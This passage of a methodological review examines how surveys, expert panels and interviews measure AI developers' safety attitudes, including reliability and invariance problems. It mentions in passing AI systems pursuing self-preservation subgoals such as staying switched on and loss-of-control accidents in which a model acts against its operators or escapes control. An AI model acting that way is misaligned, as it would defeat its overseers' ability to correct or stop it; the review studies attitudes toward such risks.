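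Familiarity with safety concepts went with greater concern. For example, only 15% of the people who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AIs off. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Knowing about "instrumental convergence," the idea that AIs with different goals would pursue similar subgoals such as staying switched on, had a correlation of −.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. That is about 5% of the variance. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well, while 37% knew at least a little about it.)

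Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read more about it. His recruitment method may have strengthened the link between familiarity and concern, because most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship program on AI risk, which also funded the study, and were likely to be both concerned and well informed.

His own experiment is a better test of whether information changes minds. Each person read one of four short texts, then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics simply lack information, because the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

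The comparisons between professions are even weaker. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people, of whom 57 would be academics, 14 would work in industry and 8 would be safety researchers.

### Developers who build on existing models

Most AI developers adapt a model that someone else has trained and build a product around it. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed 86 others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To screen out people without relevant experience, they asked about recent projects and rejected 42 of the 128 recruits.

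The 43 survey statements came from themes in the interviews. Respondents rated how important it was to check for eight safety concerns, how often they took certain precautions, and how strongly they agreed that various things made safety work difficult.

All eight concerns averaged between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5. The highest average was for unsafe content in the data used to adapt a model, and the lowest was for irresponsible or unintended use of the product. Because all the averages were near the top of the scale, their order means little. Reported practices varied more. Developers most often reported following security practices and checking the quality of their data. They least often reported collecting users' feedback about safety, and about one in eight never collected it.

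Gao and colleagues then compared these priorities with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Of these cases, 50% involved unreliable models, 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, and only 8% involved problems with the data used to adapt models. The researchers conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse.

Checking the survey against events is useful, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The database mostly records what users could see, such as a biased answer, not its cause. If biased training data produced the answer, a developer who put data first was focusing on the right problem. Developers may also have rated misuse lower because they have less control over it than over their own data.

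In this study, "AI safety" mainly meant problems such as privacy breaches, harmful output and unreliable performance. The interviewers treated superintelligent machines replacing humans as outside its scope. A developer who rated every concern as extremely important might therefore still have put the risk of extinction at zero, and a developer who worried about extinction had no place to say so.

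### An expert panel on 24 risks

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This can reveal that two experts disagree only because they understood a term differently, which an ordinary survey would record as a difference of opinion. But the final answers are no longer independent, so agreement among the 272 experts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered separately.

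For each risk, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm from 2025 to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic," covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level. The highest probability among the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%.

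The threshold for these figures is much lower than for the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, so they are less alarming than the comparison may suggest. A million deaths would be a disaster, but humanity would survive. The two examples are not equivalent either, since treating them as equal would value each life at only $100,000. An expert who expects a financial crash and one who expects a pandemic could give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and say that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

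The study is more useful for asking experts separately about each risk's probability, its severity, who was most vulnerable to it, and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Most of the other surveys don't separate likelihood from responsibility this clearly. However, the experts judged who is responsible in general, which doesn't show whether a developer feels personally responsible.

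### What a single question loses and gains

None of these surveys produces a score the way the student instruments do. The table shows each survey's closest equivalent to a multi-item scale.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Closest thing to a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 conference authors | 17% | None; one question per topic |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors | 15% | Two related questions per person about very bad outcomes |
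| Field | 111 experts | About 10% | Nine statements, compared in pairs |
| Gao and colleagues | 86 developers | Paid volunteers | 43 statements grouped by theme |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Expert panel | Separate ratings of each risk |

The first four report neither a reliability coefficient nor a factor analysis for their questions. Gao and colleagues report agreement of .71, but this is between two researchers sorting incidents and does not concern the survey. The Delphi ratings are separate judgments that nobody meant to sum, so we would learn little from calculating alpha for them.

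Researchers who ask one question once cannot tell how much of the variation in the answers is random. Someone who says 10% today might say 5% next week. Such errors matter little for group averages, but they weaken correlations. Suppose agreement with a single statement has a reliability of .5 and a familiarity rating has one of .7. A true correlation of −.39 would then appear as −.23, the figure Field found for instrumental convergence. The real link between knowledge and concern could therefore be stronger than his results suggest.

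A single question also cannot show whether respondents interpret it the same way. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers about whether AI could come to have experiences of its own, and 68% agreed with a statement that developers should begin putting safeguards in place now. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify what the risks were or who faced them. Some respondents may have had risks to people in mind, and others risks to AI systems. With several more specific statements, a factor analysis could have shown whether these were separate attitudes. Testing measurement invariance also requires several items.

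AI Impacts dealt with part of this problem by giving different wordings to random groups and by having people think aloud while answering draft questions. Comparing the groups shows how much answers depend on wording, but not how consistent each person is. Everyone also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, so a researcher could use the public data to check whether people who gave a high probability on one question also gave a high one on the other.

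Asking a single question about each topic keeps a survey short, so busy people are more likely to finish it, and leaves room for more topics. The results are also easier to understand. A manager learns more from hearing that 31% would resign or threaten to resign than from an average of 3.9 on a commitment scale. Researchers can also keep questions that divide people, like the ones dropped from the Chinese scale for medical AI.

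A single question is easiest to justify when it asks for the probability of a particular event, because averaging that probability with answers about other events would produce a meaningless number. A feeling of responsibility is not tied to one event and appears in many situations, so several items are likely to measure it better than one.

### Staff at frontier AI companies

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have set out to sample the staff of frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models. The existing surveys include some of these people, but too few to describe them as a group. In the Delphi study, only nine of the 272 experts reported working at such a company, and those nine were not a random sample. Even if they had been, and five of them held some view, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who hold it would run from about 21%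 to 86%.

The surveys of published authors include many people in industry. AI Impacts reports that this group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also at least 5%. But "industry" covers everyone from bank researchers to people training frontier models, and sampling authors misses the engineers, security staff and product managers who may decide how carefully a company tests a model before release. Open letters and press interviews include frontier staff, but only those who chose to speak, so they cannot show how many colleagues agree.

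A proper survey would need a list of staff to sample from, which in practice requires the company's cooperation. But the company's involvement could make staff less frank about their employer. Recruiting through professional networks would not involve the employer, but researchers would not know whom the respondents represent.

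## Whether the constructs match AI developers' safety attitudes

One hazard is a loss-of-control accident, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and does serious damage before they can stop it. To learn a developer's safety attitude toward this hazard, a researcher would need to ask the developer how likely the accident is, how much it would matter, whose duty it is to prevent it, and what they intend to do. The table compares the instruments for engineers with these four questions.

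| Instrument | How likely the harm is | How much it matters | Whose duty it is | What the person intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIT-2 and ESIT (moral reasoning) | No | Indirectly, through the reasons people rank highest | No | Asks what a character should do, but doesn't score the answer |
| EERI and EPSRI (reasoning about design and process safety) | No | Indirectly, in the same way | No | Asks for a decision, but doesn't score it |
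| TESSE (noticing ethical issues) | No | No | No | No |
| EPRA (social responsibility) | No | Partly, through the value of helping people | Yes, but mainly a duty to help people in need | Partly, such as accepting lower pay |
| EPMI (moral identity) | No | Partly, as how central being ethical is to oneself | Partly | No |
| RAISE (responsible use of AI) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but averaged with the other two |

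The empty column on likelihood makes sense for a classroom test, because students are supposed to accept the facts given in each dilemma. In the one about the soap box car, for example, they aren't supposed to argue that the steering wheel might work.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review, defines attitudes as how much people value responsible AI relative to competing priorities such as speed to market. By that definition, we learn little about a developer's attitude if they give top ratings to both safety and speed. Ranking questions force a choice, but in the reasoning tests, respondents rank reasons rather than choosing between a safer product and an earlier release.

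Researchers can ask about intentions more concretely. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, describes a company whose products may harm people's privacy. Students can answer that they would refuse to apply for any job at the company, or only for jobs on the teams involved. Refusing the whole company means giving up more jobs, so the answer gives some indication of what the student would sacrifice, although it is only a prediction.

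Some evidence suggests that AI experts disagree more about danger than about duty. Field asked experts to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, people in industry averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57, so the first group tended to agree and the second to disagree. On whether technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, the averages were 3.71 and 4.71, so both groups tended to agree. The groups were tiny, but a survey with only the second statement would have shown much less disagreement.

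### Two developers with the same score

Suppose Ruth and Owen work on the same AI model and give identical answers on a responsibility scale. Both strongly agree that they would report a fault, that developers must protect the public, and that safety can justify a delay. But Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will cause a serious loss-of-control accident, while Owen puts the chance at 0.1%.

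They also agree that such an accident would be 1,000 times as bad as a month's delay, and that a month of extra testing would remove a tenth of the risk. By Ruth's estimate, the testing lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, which is worth 20 months of delay. By Owen's, it lowers the chance by 0.01 points, which is worth a tenth of a month. Ruth should therefore argue for the delay and Owen against it, even though they have the same values and the same score.

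Estimates this far apart do occur. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Ordinary developers, who aren't selected for disagreement, probably differ less. But the journalist Dylan Matthews reports that long exposure to the other side's arguments did not change the participants' beliefs much, so Ruth and Owen might not converge by talking it over.

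A reasoning test would not distinguish Ruth from Owen either. Its dilemma might involve a model that behaves strangely in one test on the day before its release. Ruth would postpone the release and Owen would go ahead, but both would rank "Would people who never agreed to the risk bear the harm?" first and answer everything else the same way. Their P and N2 scores would be identical, since neither score reflects the decision or the facts they assume. A colleague who shares Ruth's 20% estimate but worries mainly about being blamed would score much lower than she would.

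It would help to ask each developer two more questions, how likely an accident is and the highest probability at which they would still release the model without the extra month. On the figures above, Ruth and Owen should both answer 1% to the second question, which would show that they disagree about the facts. If Owen answered 30%, they would also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. People may find such a threshold hard to state, but it would be more informative than another agree-or-disagree item.

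### What engineering and AI work have in common

A developer can expect an accident and still do nothing about it, so the constructs in the student instruments remain useful. Much of what they cover also comes up in software work. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One, who was working on hospital software, thought an update that a manager wanted to rush out would endanger patients. He told the manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. A process-safety dilemma also involves a deadline, a boss and people who could get hurt.

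Developers of AI products describe similar pressures. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM. Nine said that time pressure led them to put off safeguards, and ten said that safeguards competed with business priorities. Questions about sense of duty, willingness to raise a concern, and how respondents weigh safety against deadlines would need only modest rewording for these developers.

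Scenarios are easy to replace too, as Rest's group found with the DIT. In one case from the IBM interviews, a team's product depended on a tool that another team had built. The tool had a security vulnerability, and fixing it was not a priority for the other team. A test could ask whether to release the product and have respondents rank considerations such as these:

- Would my team get the blame for a breach? (personal interest)
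- Does company policy allow a release with a known vulnerability? (maintaining norms)
- Would the customers whose data is at risk accept this policy if they knew about it? (postconventional)

The case for transfer is good when everyone accepts that the hazard exists, as with this vulnerability. A fair scenario about loss of control is harder to write. If the scenario states a 20% chance of an accident, Owen may find it too far-fetched. If it gives no figure, he and Ruth will each assume their own and in effect answer different questions. One solution is to randomly assign people to versions that state a 0.1% or a 20% chance. Comparing their decisions would show how much those decisions depend on the assumed risk.

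### Unsettled norms and disputed hazards

A licensed engineer who approves an unsafe design can lose the license. Software developers have professional codes, but Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, describe these codes as weakly enforced. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct are a poor guide for software engineers. New technology can also make it unclear what ethical conduct would be, and Clancy and Gammon (2021), in *The Ultimate Goal of Ethics Education Should Be More Ethical Behaviors*, use self-driving cars as an example.

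Unsettled norms could distort scores on a reasoning test. An AI developer may rank "Does the design meet the standard?" lower than a civil engineer would, because no accepted standard specifies how much testing a new model needs. The developer could then get a higher P score than the engineer simply by working in a field with fewer rules.

Many engineers in industry work without a license, and AI developers do have some rules, so the contrast between them is easy to exaggerate. Eleven of the IBM developers prioritized risks that could put them in breach of regulations. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, European professionals often traced their familiarity with privacy and security to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. AI developers probably have firmer norms for privacy than for loss of control.

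Disagreement about the hazards is a more serious obstacle. Chemical engineers can study past explosions, but estimates of existential risk from AI depend on theoretical arguments and judgments about events that have never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate these estimates. Equally careful people can reach low or high figures depending on whether they expect AI to remain a controllable tool or to act as an agent with its own goals.

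This makes some plausible survey items misleading. Ruth would agree with "AI companies should slow down to prevent loss of control," and Owen would not. He would then score as less responsible, when he only thinks the accident is unlikely. A conditional item avoids this: "If I thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of our model escaping our control, I would ask for a delay." Both could agree with that. But they would be predicting their own behavior, and their predictions may be wrong.

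Some low estimates come from self-interest rather than careful thought. Owen may believe 0.1% because he has examined the arguments or because his bonus depends on the release, and neither a responsibility scale nor a reasoning test would show which.

### What 35 developers at IBM described

The IBM developers came from different teams building agentic products, which use software tools and take several steps toward a goal with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then chose a risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and safeguards. Lee and colleagues organized the interviews around the developers' awareness of the risks, motivation to address them and ability to do so.

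| Part | Obstacle | Developers who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No specific guidance, so they relied on their own judgment | 9 |
| Motivation | Engineering cost of safeguards | 22 |
| | Limited ownership of risks | 15 |
| | Safeguards that reduced the product's performance | 12 |
| Ability | Safeguards that were themselves inconsistent | 17 |
| | No mature safeguards | 13 |
| | No good way to assess the risks | 10 |

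These are counts of people who brought up an obstacle in conversation, so others may have faced it without mentioning it.

The developers were most aware of risks that could stop their products from working. For example, 19 discussed inaccurate models, whose errors can build up over a long task. They said less about wider effects such as job losses. The researchers may have encouraged this focus by asking about risks to each person's product. Lee and colleagues also list privacy among the neglected concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that 14 developers worried about leaks of confidential or personal information.

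Most ethics instruments don't measure whether respondents notice ethical problems, because they describe the problem to them. Developers have to notice these problems themselves at work, and *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), which draws on 40 interviews, found that developers often don't realize how many ethical decisions they make. TESSE comes closest to testing this awareness, but even it tells respondents to look for ethical issues.

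The 15 developers who described limited ownership pose a problem for measures of duty. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and dismissed regulatory concerns as "not really my concern," but accepted responsibility for making the system's behavior as reproducible as he could. He might strongly agree that he is responsible for the safety of his work while defining that work narrowly. If five teams each feel fully responsible for their own component, their average score will be close to the maximum, even if nobody is responsible for what happens when the components interact. Asking who should deal with a particular risk, and comparing the answers across teams, would expose that gap.

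A missing safeguard doesn't necessarily mean that a developer doesn't care. The developer may be well aware of the risk and eager to reduce it, but have no method that works. One developer called his team's disclaimer "a crappy solution." Many of the available safeguards use one language model to check another, so both can fail in similar ways. Others restrict what the product can do, which makes it less useful.

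The study covers a single company with an AI ethics board, and the researchers recruited people who had already worked on these risks. Developers elsewhere may be less aware of them. The three people who coded the interviews were also IBM employees at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues outside the company. The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common they are in the industry.

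### The power to act on a concern

One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed had raised concerns on two projects. When he reported a problem in a safety simulation for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a data entry error. On the other project, he objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client cut him off, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He would probably have scored about the same on a responsibility scale both times. The outcomes differed because the company wanted its crane simulation to be right, while the insurance client didn't care about the rounding.

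Willingness to object also depends on personal circumstances. Interviewees mentioned savings, dependents and the risk of a bad reference. An engineer on an American work visa who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. An item such as "I would refuse to work on an unsafe product" would therefore partly measure financial and legal security. It would also miss quieter forms of resistance. One researcher who had ethical objections to a facial identification project persuaded managers to change its direction by arguing that the team was understaffed. Another respondent deliberately did poor work on a system for getting around spam filters.

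The participants in this study volunteered because they had a concern to report, and not all of them worked on AI, so the study cannot show how often developers give in. Miklian and Hoelscher report a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which about 80% agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work. When asked what they would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% said they would still build it, and the rest said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

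Those two figures may not show a gap between respondents' ethical views and their conduct, because respondents could agree that ethical issues exist without objecting to this feature. Some may have thought that the security benefits justified it. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest job pressure, a sense of duty, or a belief that someone else would do the work anyway. Each explanation would call for a different response from an employer, and the survey cannot distinguish between them. The sample was also not random.

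*Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson, 2025) cites research suggesting that students who expect to have no influence at work may stop seeing ethics as their responsibility. If the same happens to developers, a low duty score could result from how a company treats objections, and a researcher could mistake bad management for a lack of conscience. The index partly addresses this with questions about whether workplaces respond to ethical concerns. Researchers surveying AI developers could also ask who can stop a release and what happened the last time someone tried. If several members of the same team answered, the researchers could check whether their accounts agree.

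Legal protection also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that public employees generally have stronger whistleblower protections than private employees, and raises the question of whether these protections should cover contractors. An employee and a contractor at the same AI company could be equally willing to report a danger, but the contractor might have more to lose by doing so.

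## Whether reliability and comparability carry over to AI developers

Even if a questionnaire worked well among students and its questions suit developers, developers' scores can be too noisy to use or mean something different from students' scores. Reliability depends partly on how much the people in a group differ, so a reliability of .80 in a class can fall to .60 in a company whose staff answer just as carefully but have more similar attitudes.

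### How a narrower group lowers reliability

The textbook OnlineStatBook defines reliability as belonging to a test "in a given population," and the arithmetic follows from that definition. With V for the variance of a group's scores and E for the error variance, reliability is R = 1 − E/V, which makes the error variance V(1 − R). If a new group has the same error variance but a different spread of scores, then:

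$$R_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{new}}}\,(1 - R_{\text{old}})$$

If the variance of scores halves while the error variance stays the same, a reliability of .80 falls to 1 − 2 × .20 = .60. A 29% drop in the standard deviation is enough to halve the variance. If the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, reliability falls to .20.

Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated candidates who sat the same exam twice, with a reliability of .897. Only the 1,565 who passed the first time then sat it a third time. Their scores on the second and third sittings correlated at .704, close to the .70 that the formula predicts. The exam was equally precise for both groups, with a standard error of measurement of about 3.1 percentage points.

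The same thing happened in a real exam for British physicians, in which only those who pass Part 1 can take Part 2. From late 2005 to 2008, Part 2 had a lower reliability than Part 1 (.83, against .91) but a smaller standard error (2.8 points, against 3.3). Judging by reliability alone would have made Part 1 wrongly seem more precise.

AI developers at one company may well have similar attitudes, since they went through the same hiring process and work under the same policies. But the RAISE data weakly suggest otherwise. On the do-no-harm subscale, Mirsch and colleagues report a standard deviation of .65 for 43 people in computing, compared with .57 for civil engineers and .55 for mechanical engineers. Those 43 people probably had many different employers, so a single company could be more uniform, or it could be split into two camps. The only way to find out is to recalculate reliability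 from the developers' own answers.

Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that smaller differences between people lower reliability but make it easier to detect an effect on a group's average. Suppose a company's staff had half the variance of the RAISE sample on do-no-harm. Reliability would fall from .69 to .38, which is too low for ranking people, but the average of 100 employees would have a standard error of .040 points instead of .056. Low reliability is therefore no reason to abandon a survey used only to track a company's average from year to year.

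### How precise one person's score is

The do-no-harm scores have a standard deviation of about .56 points and an omega of .69. The standard error of measurement is:

$$0.56 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.31$$

A 95% interval extends about .61 points on either side of a score, so for a developer who scores 4.0 it runs from 3.4 to 4.6. If scores follow a normal curve around the average of 3.95, the developer's level of concern could rank anywhere from the bottom sixth of the sample to the top eighth.

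Comparing two people is harder still, because both scores contain error. Their scores would have to differ by about .87 points before a manager could be 95% confident that the difference was real. A developer's 3.6 and a colleague's 4.4 are too close. The average scores of two departments of 50 people each would need to differ by only about .22 points.

These figures are probably optimistic. Mirsch and colleagues surveyed each person once, and omega, which is calculated from a single sitting, doesn't reflect changes in a person's answers from week to week. The standard error is also an average over the whole group, and Tighe and colleagues warn against applying it to individuals with extreme scores, the people a company would most want to identify.

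Even a much better instrument would misclassify many people near a cutoff. In the exam simulation, where reliability was .90, 458 of the 1,565 candidates who passed the first time failed the second time, although their true ability had not changed. A company that used a cutoff on a safety questionnaire to decide who may approve a release would make more errors of the same kind.

### The Civic-Minded Graduate Scale among engineers

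The Civic-Minded Graduate Scale has 30 items about a person's ability and desire to work with others for the common good. Hess and colleagues found that its original structure does not fit science and engineering students. Lin and Hess describe a five-factor replacement in *Validating the Civic-Minded Graduate Scale with First-Year Engineering Students Using Mixed Methods*. It kept 21 of the 30 items and accounted for 57.5% of the variance.

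Sources disagree about how many domains the failed structure had. Kim and Bairaktarova describe three (knowledge, skills and dispositions), while Lin and Hess add a fourth, behavioral intentions. Researchers had often ignored the domains and used one total score, and a single factor accounted for 45% to 50% of the variance. The total score may therefore have carried over to engineering better than the separate domain scores did, but the percentages can't confirm this because they come from different sets of items.

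Lin and Hess then surveyed 419 first-year engineering students and interviewed 11. The students averaged 6.7 out of 9 on a statement that the main purpose of work is to improve society, but the interviewees did not describe this as the main purpose of their own work. Several also spoke of a duty not to harm their communities, whereas the items on that factor were about improving them. Similarly, an AI developer whose employer has a public mission to benefit humanity may agree with an item because it sounds like the mission statement, and a developer who thinks mainly about avoiding accidents may find no item that fits.

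Failures like this one probably often go unnoticed. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely test measurement invariance and that violations are common. In nearly half of the comparisons that failed configural invariance, the weakest form, the two groups differed even in the number of factors.

### How many developers an invariance test needs

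A proper study would give the same items to AI developers and a comparison group, in the same language and format and at about the same time. It would then fit the factor model in each group and test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal. Students are a poor comparison group because they differ from developers in age and employment as well as in what they build. Software engineers of similar seniority who do not work on AI would make any difference easier to interpret.

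Published advice on sample size varies. For confirmatory factor analysis, Stefana and colleagues cite a common rule of 10 to 20 people for each quantity the model estimates. RAISE's final model estimates 33 quantities (15 loadings, 15 error variances and three correlations between factors), so it would need 330 to 660 people under this rule. Mirsch and colleagues had 235, about seven per quantity. For invariance tests, *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* cites a minimum of 200 people per group. *Measurement and structural invariance of the social determinants of health questionnaire (SDH-Q)* started from 300 and raised the target to 430 per group to allow for missing answers.

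Stefana and colleagues advise at least 300 people for an exploratory analysis, but say that fewer than 150 can be defensible if the factors explain more than half of the variation in every item. In RAISE's do-no-harm subscale, the factor explains between 14% and 40% of the variation in each item, so a developer study could not use this exception.

Surveys of AI conference authors get response rates of 15% to 17%. At those rates, researchers would have to invite 1,800 to 2,000 developers to get 300 responses. Few companies train frontier models, and the teams that decide how to test and release them are much smaller than the companies. A team of 150 could not supply 200 responses even if everyone took part. Combining several companies helps only if their staff understand the items in the same way, which is another invariance question. With 400 respondents from three companies, the groups being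 compared would average 133 people each.

Researchers could use a smaller sample if they tested only the seven do-no-harm items. A one-factor model of these items has only 14 quantities to estimate, so 140 to 280 people per group would satisfy the first rule. The researchers could then make no claims about transparency or privacy.

Some methodologists would object to requiring an invariance test. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a critique of a checklist for questionnaire analysis, argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. It is not sufficient because the test misses anything that affects all the items equally, such as uniformly flattering answers. Nor is it necessary, on this view, because items can legitimately work differently in different groups. If developers agree less than students with a statement about external audits because they know what audits involve,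 that knowledge could be part of their attitude rather than a source of bias.

This is a reasonable defense of a modest claim. A researcher can always report that developers agreed less with these seven statements. To make the stronger claim that developers feel less responsible for preventing harm, the researcher needs some reason to think the statements reflect responsibility equally well in both groups. An invariance test could provide one, as could interviews about how each group understood the items.

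### A scale built for software professionals

In *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)*, Kuutila, Ralph and colleagues (2025) started with working professionals, which avoided the problem of moving a student scale into the workplace. Their scale measures attitudes to tools people use alone, such as programming languages, and to systems they need for working together, such as documentation and code review.

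Eight experts wrote 128 candidate items and ChatGPT produced another 100. The team cut these to 82, and 23 experts rated how favorable each one was toward the infrastructure. The best 20 went into a survey of software professionals, 225 of whom gave usable answers. They had an average of ten years' experience. The researchers used half of the sample to select items and the other half to test the result, a safeguard that RAISE lacks. The final 11 items formed two factors and fitted very well in the second half (CFI .993, RMSEA .032). (The two halves, given as 122 and 123 people, add up to 245, so either a figure is wrong or some people were in both.)

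Applying the omega formula to the published loadings gives a reliability of about .90 for the six technical items, far above the .69 for RAISE's seven do-no-harm items. This is partly because the technical items are very similar. Respondents rate whether their infrastructure is "well made," whether it "works well" and whether they are satisfied with it, whereas the do-no-harm items range from consulting the public to hiring auditors. A safety scale could reach .90 the same way, with several items on whether the respondent cares about safety, but it would then miss the differences between caring about users, bystanders and future generations.

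Starting with professionals did not establish whether groups can be compared. The survey was offered in English and 13 other languages, and 61 people answered in Portuguese, 48 in Chinese and only 21 in English. Kuutila and colleagues did not test invariance between languages, countries or jobs, which they explain is hard to afford before a scale is in use. They also did not retest anyone. Although the scale was made for professionals, academics wrote and rated most of the items, and six of the final 11 came from ChatGPT.

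The team also asked about a less sensitive subject, and recruited through social media and company channels from an industry with millions of workers. Few employees risk much by admitting that their documentation is bad, but reporting that the company ignores safety problems is a good deal riskier.

### Who answers, and how frankly

Confidentiality agreements may make staff unsure whether they can describe an unreleased model or an internal dispute, even to a researcher. The most cautious people might skip questions about these topics or the whole survey. Many employees also own shares or options in their company. This can affect even honest answers, because someone whose savings depend on a successful release has a reason to find optimistic arguments convincing. They may also worry that a bad survey result will make the news.

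Removing names gives little protection in a small team. If a survey asks for team, seniority and gender, the answers could identify the only senior woman on an evaluation team of eight. Kuutila and colleagues made every demographic question except age optional. A survey of AI developers could go further by collecting only the details it needs and publishing no results for groups of fewer than ten. But collecting fewer details would limit which groups researchers can compare.

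Developers may feel pressure from either side of the safety debate to hide their views. A developer who thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated may not want to look careless to colleagues who work on safety, while one who is frightened may not want to look disloyal or hysterical to a manager. Both might also give more extreme ratings than they believe if they expect lawmakers to read the results. An ordinary social desirability scale would miss most of this, because it is designed on the assumption that everyone agrees on which answer looks good.

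Nonresponse can distort the results even if every answer is honest. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its safety practices. If 40% of the worried employees respond and 15% of the others do, 120 of the 225 respondents will be worried. The published figure would be 53%, although the true share is 30%. Without knowing the views of the 775 employees who didn't respond, the researchers could only be sure that the true share was between 12% and 90%.

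Public evidence about staff opinion is weaker than such a survey. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter shows that more than a handful of employees support this, but not what share of staff agree, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen it.

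In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Reporting like this can reveal a disagreement that a questionnaire written six months earlier would have missed, but it doesn't measure how widespread the concern is, since "many" could mean 5% of staff or 60%.

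### Questions that conceal individual answers

Survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without learning which respondents hold it. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work," and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have considered resigning over my employer's safety practices." If the groups report averages of 1.9 and 2.2 true statements, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30% have considered resigning.

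The method assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the others. It also does not protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because an answer of five reveals that the extra statement is true of them. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of one person.

In randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance protects each answer. In one version, everyone privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who roll a 1 must say yes, those who roll a 6 must say no, and the rest tell the truth. Nobody else sees the die, so a yes may mean nothing. If π is the true share, the expected share of yes answers is:

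$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\pi$$

If 147 out of 400 people say yes, or 36.7%, the estimate of π is (.367 − .167) / .667, which is 30%.

Both methods add noise, so they need more respondents. The table assumes a true share of 30% and, for the list experiment, counts with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Method | Margin of error with 400 people | People needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|
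| Direct question, answered honestly | ±4.5 points | 400 |
| Randomized response | ±7 points | About 1,000 |
| List experiment | ±21 points | About 8,400 |

The extra noise is worthwhile only if many people would otherwise hide the truth. Suppose 30% of employees have considered resigning, but a third of them would deny it when asked directly, so the direct question gives 20%. With 400 respondents, the direct question would typically be off by about 10 points, nearly all because of those denials. The list experiment would also typically be off by about 10 points, all because of chance. Randomized response would typically be off by under 4 points, provided everyone followed the instructions.

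Some people who roll a 1 will refuse to say yes as instructed, because the answer is embarrassing and isn't true of them. The protection is also incomplete. In this example, a person who says yes has a 68% chance of having considered resigning, up from 30% before they answered, and AI developers can work that out. Researchers could give more protection by instructing fewer people to answer truthfully, but this would add even more noise.

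Neither randomized response nor a list experiment gives usable scores for individuals, so they cannot replace a multi-item scale or provide data for an ordinary factor analysis. They suit one or two questions that staff are likely to answer dishonestly. At a company with a few hundred relevant employees, randomized response is feasible, but a list experiment probably is not.

### Answers written by language models

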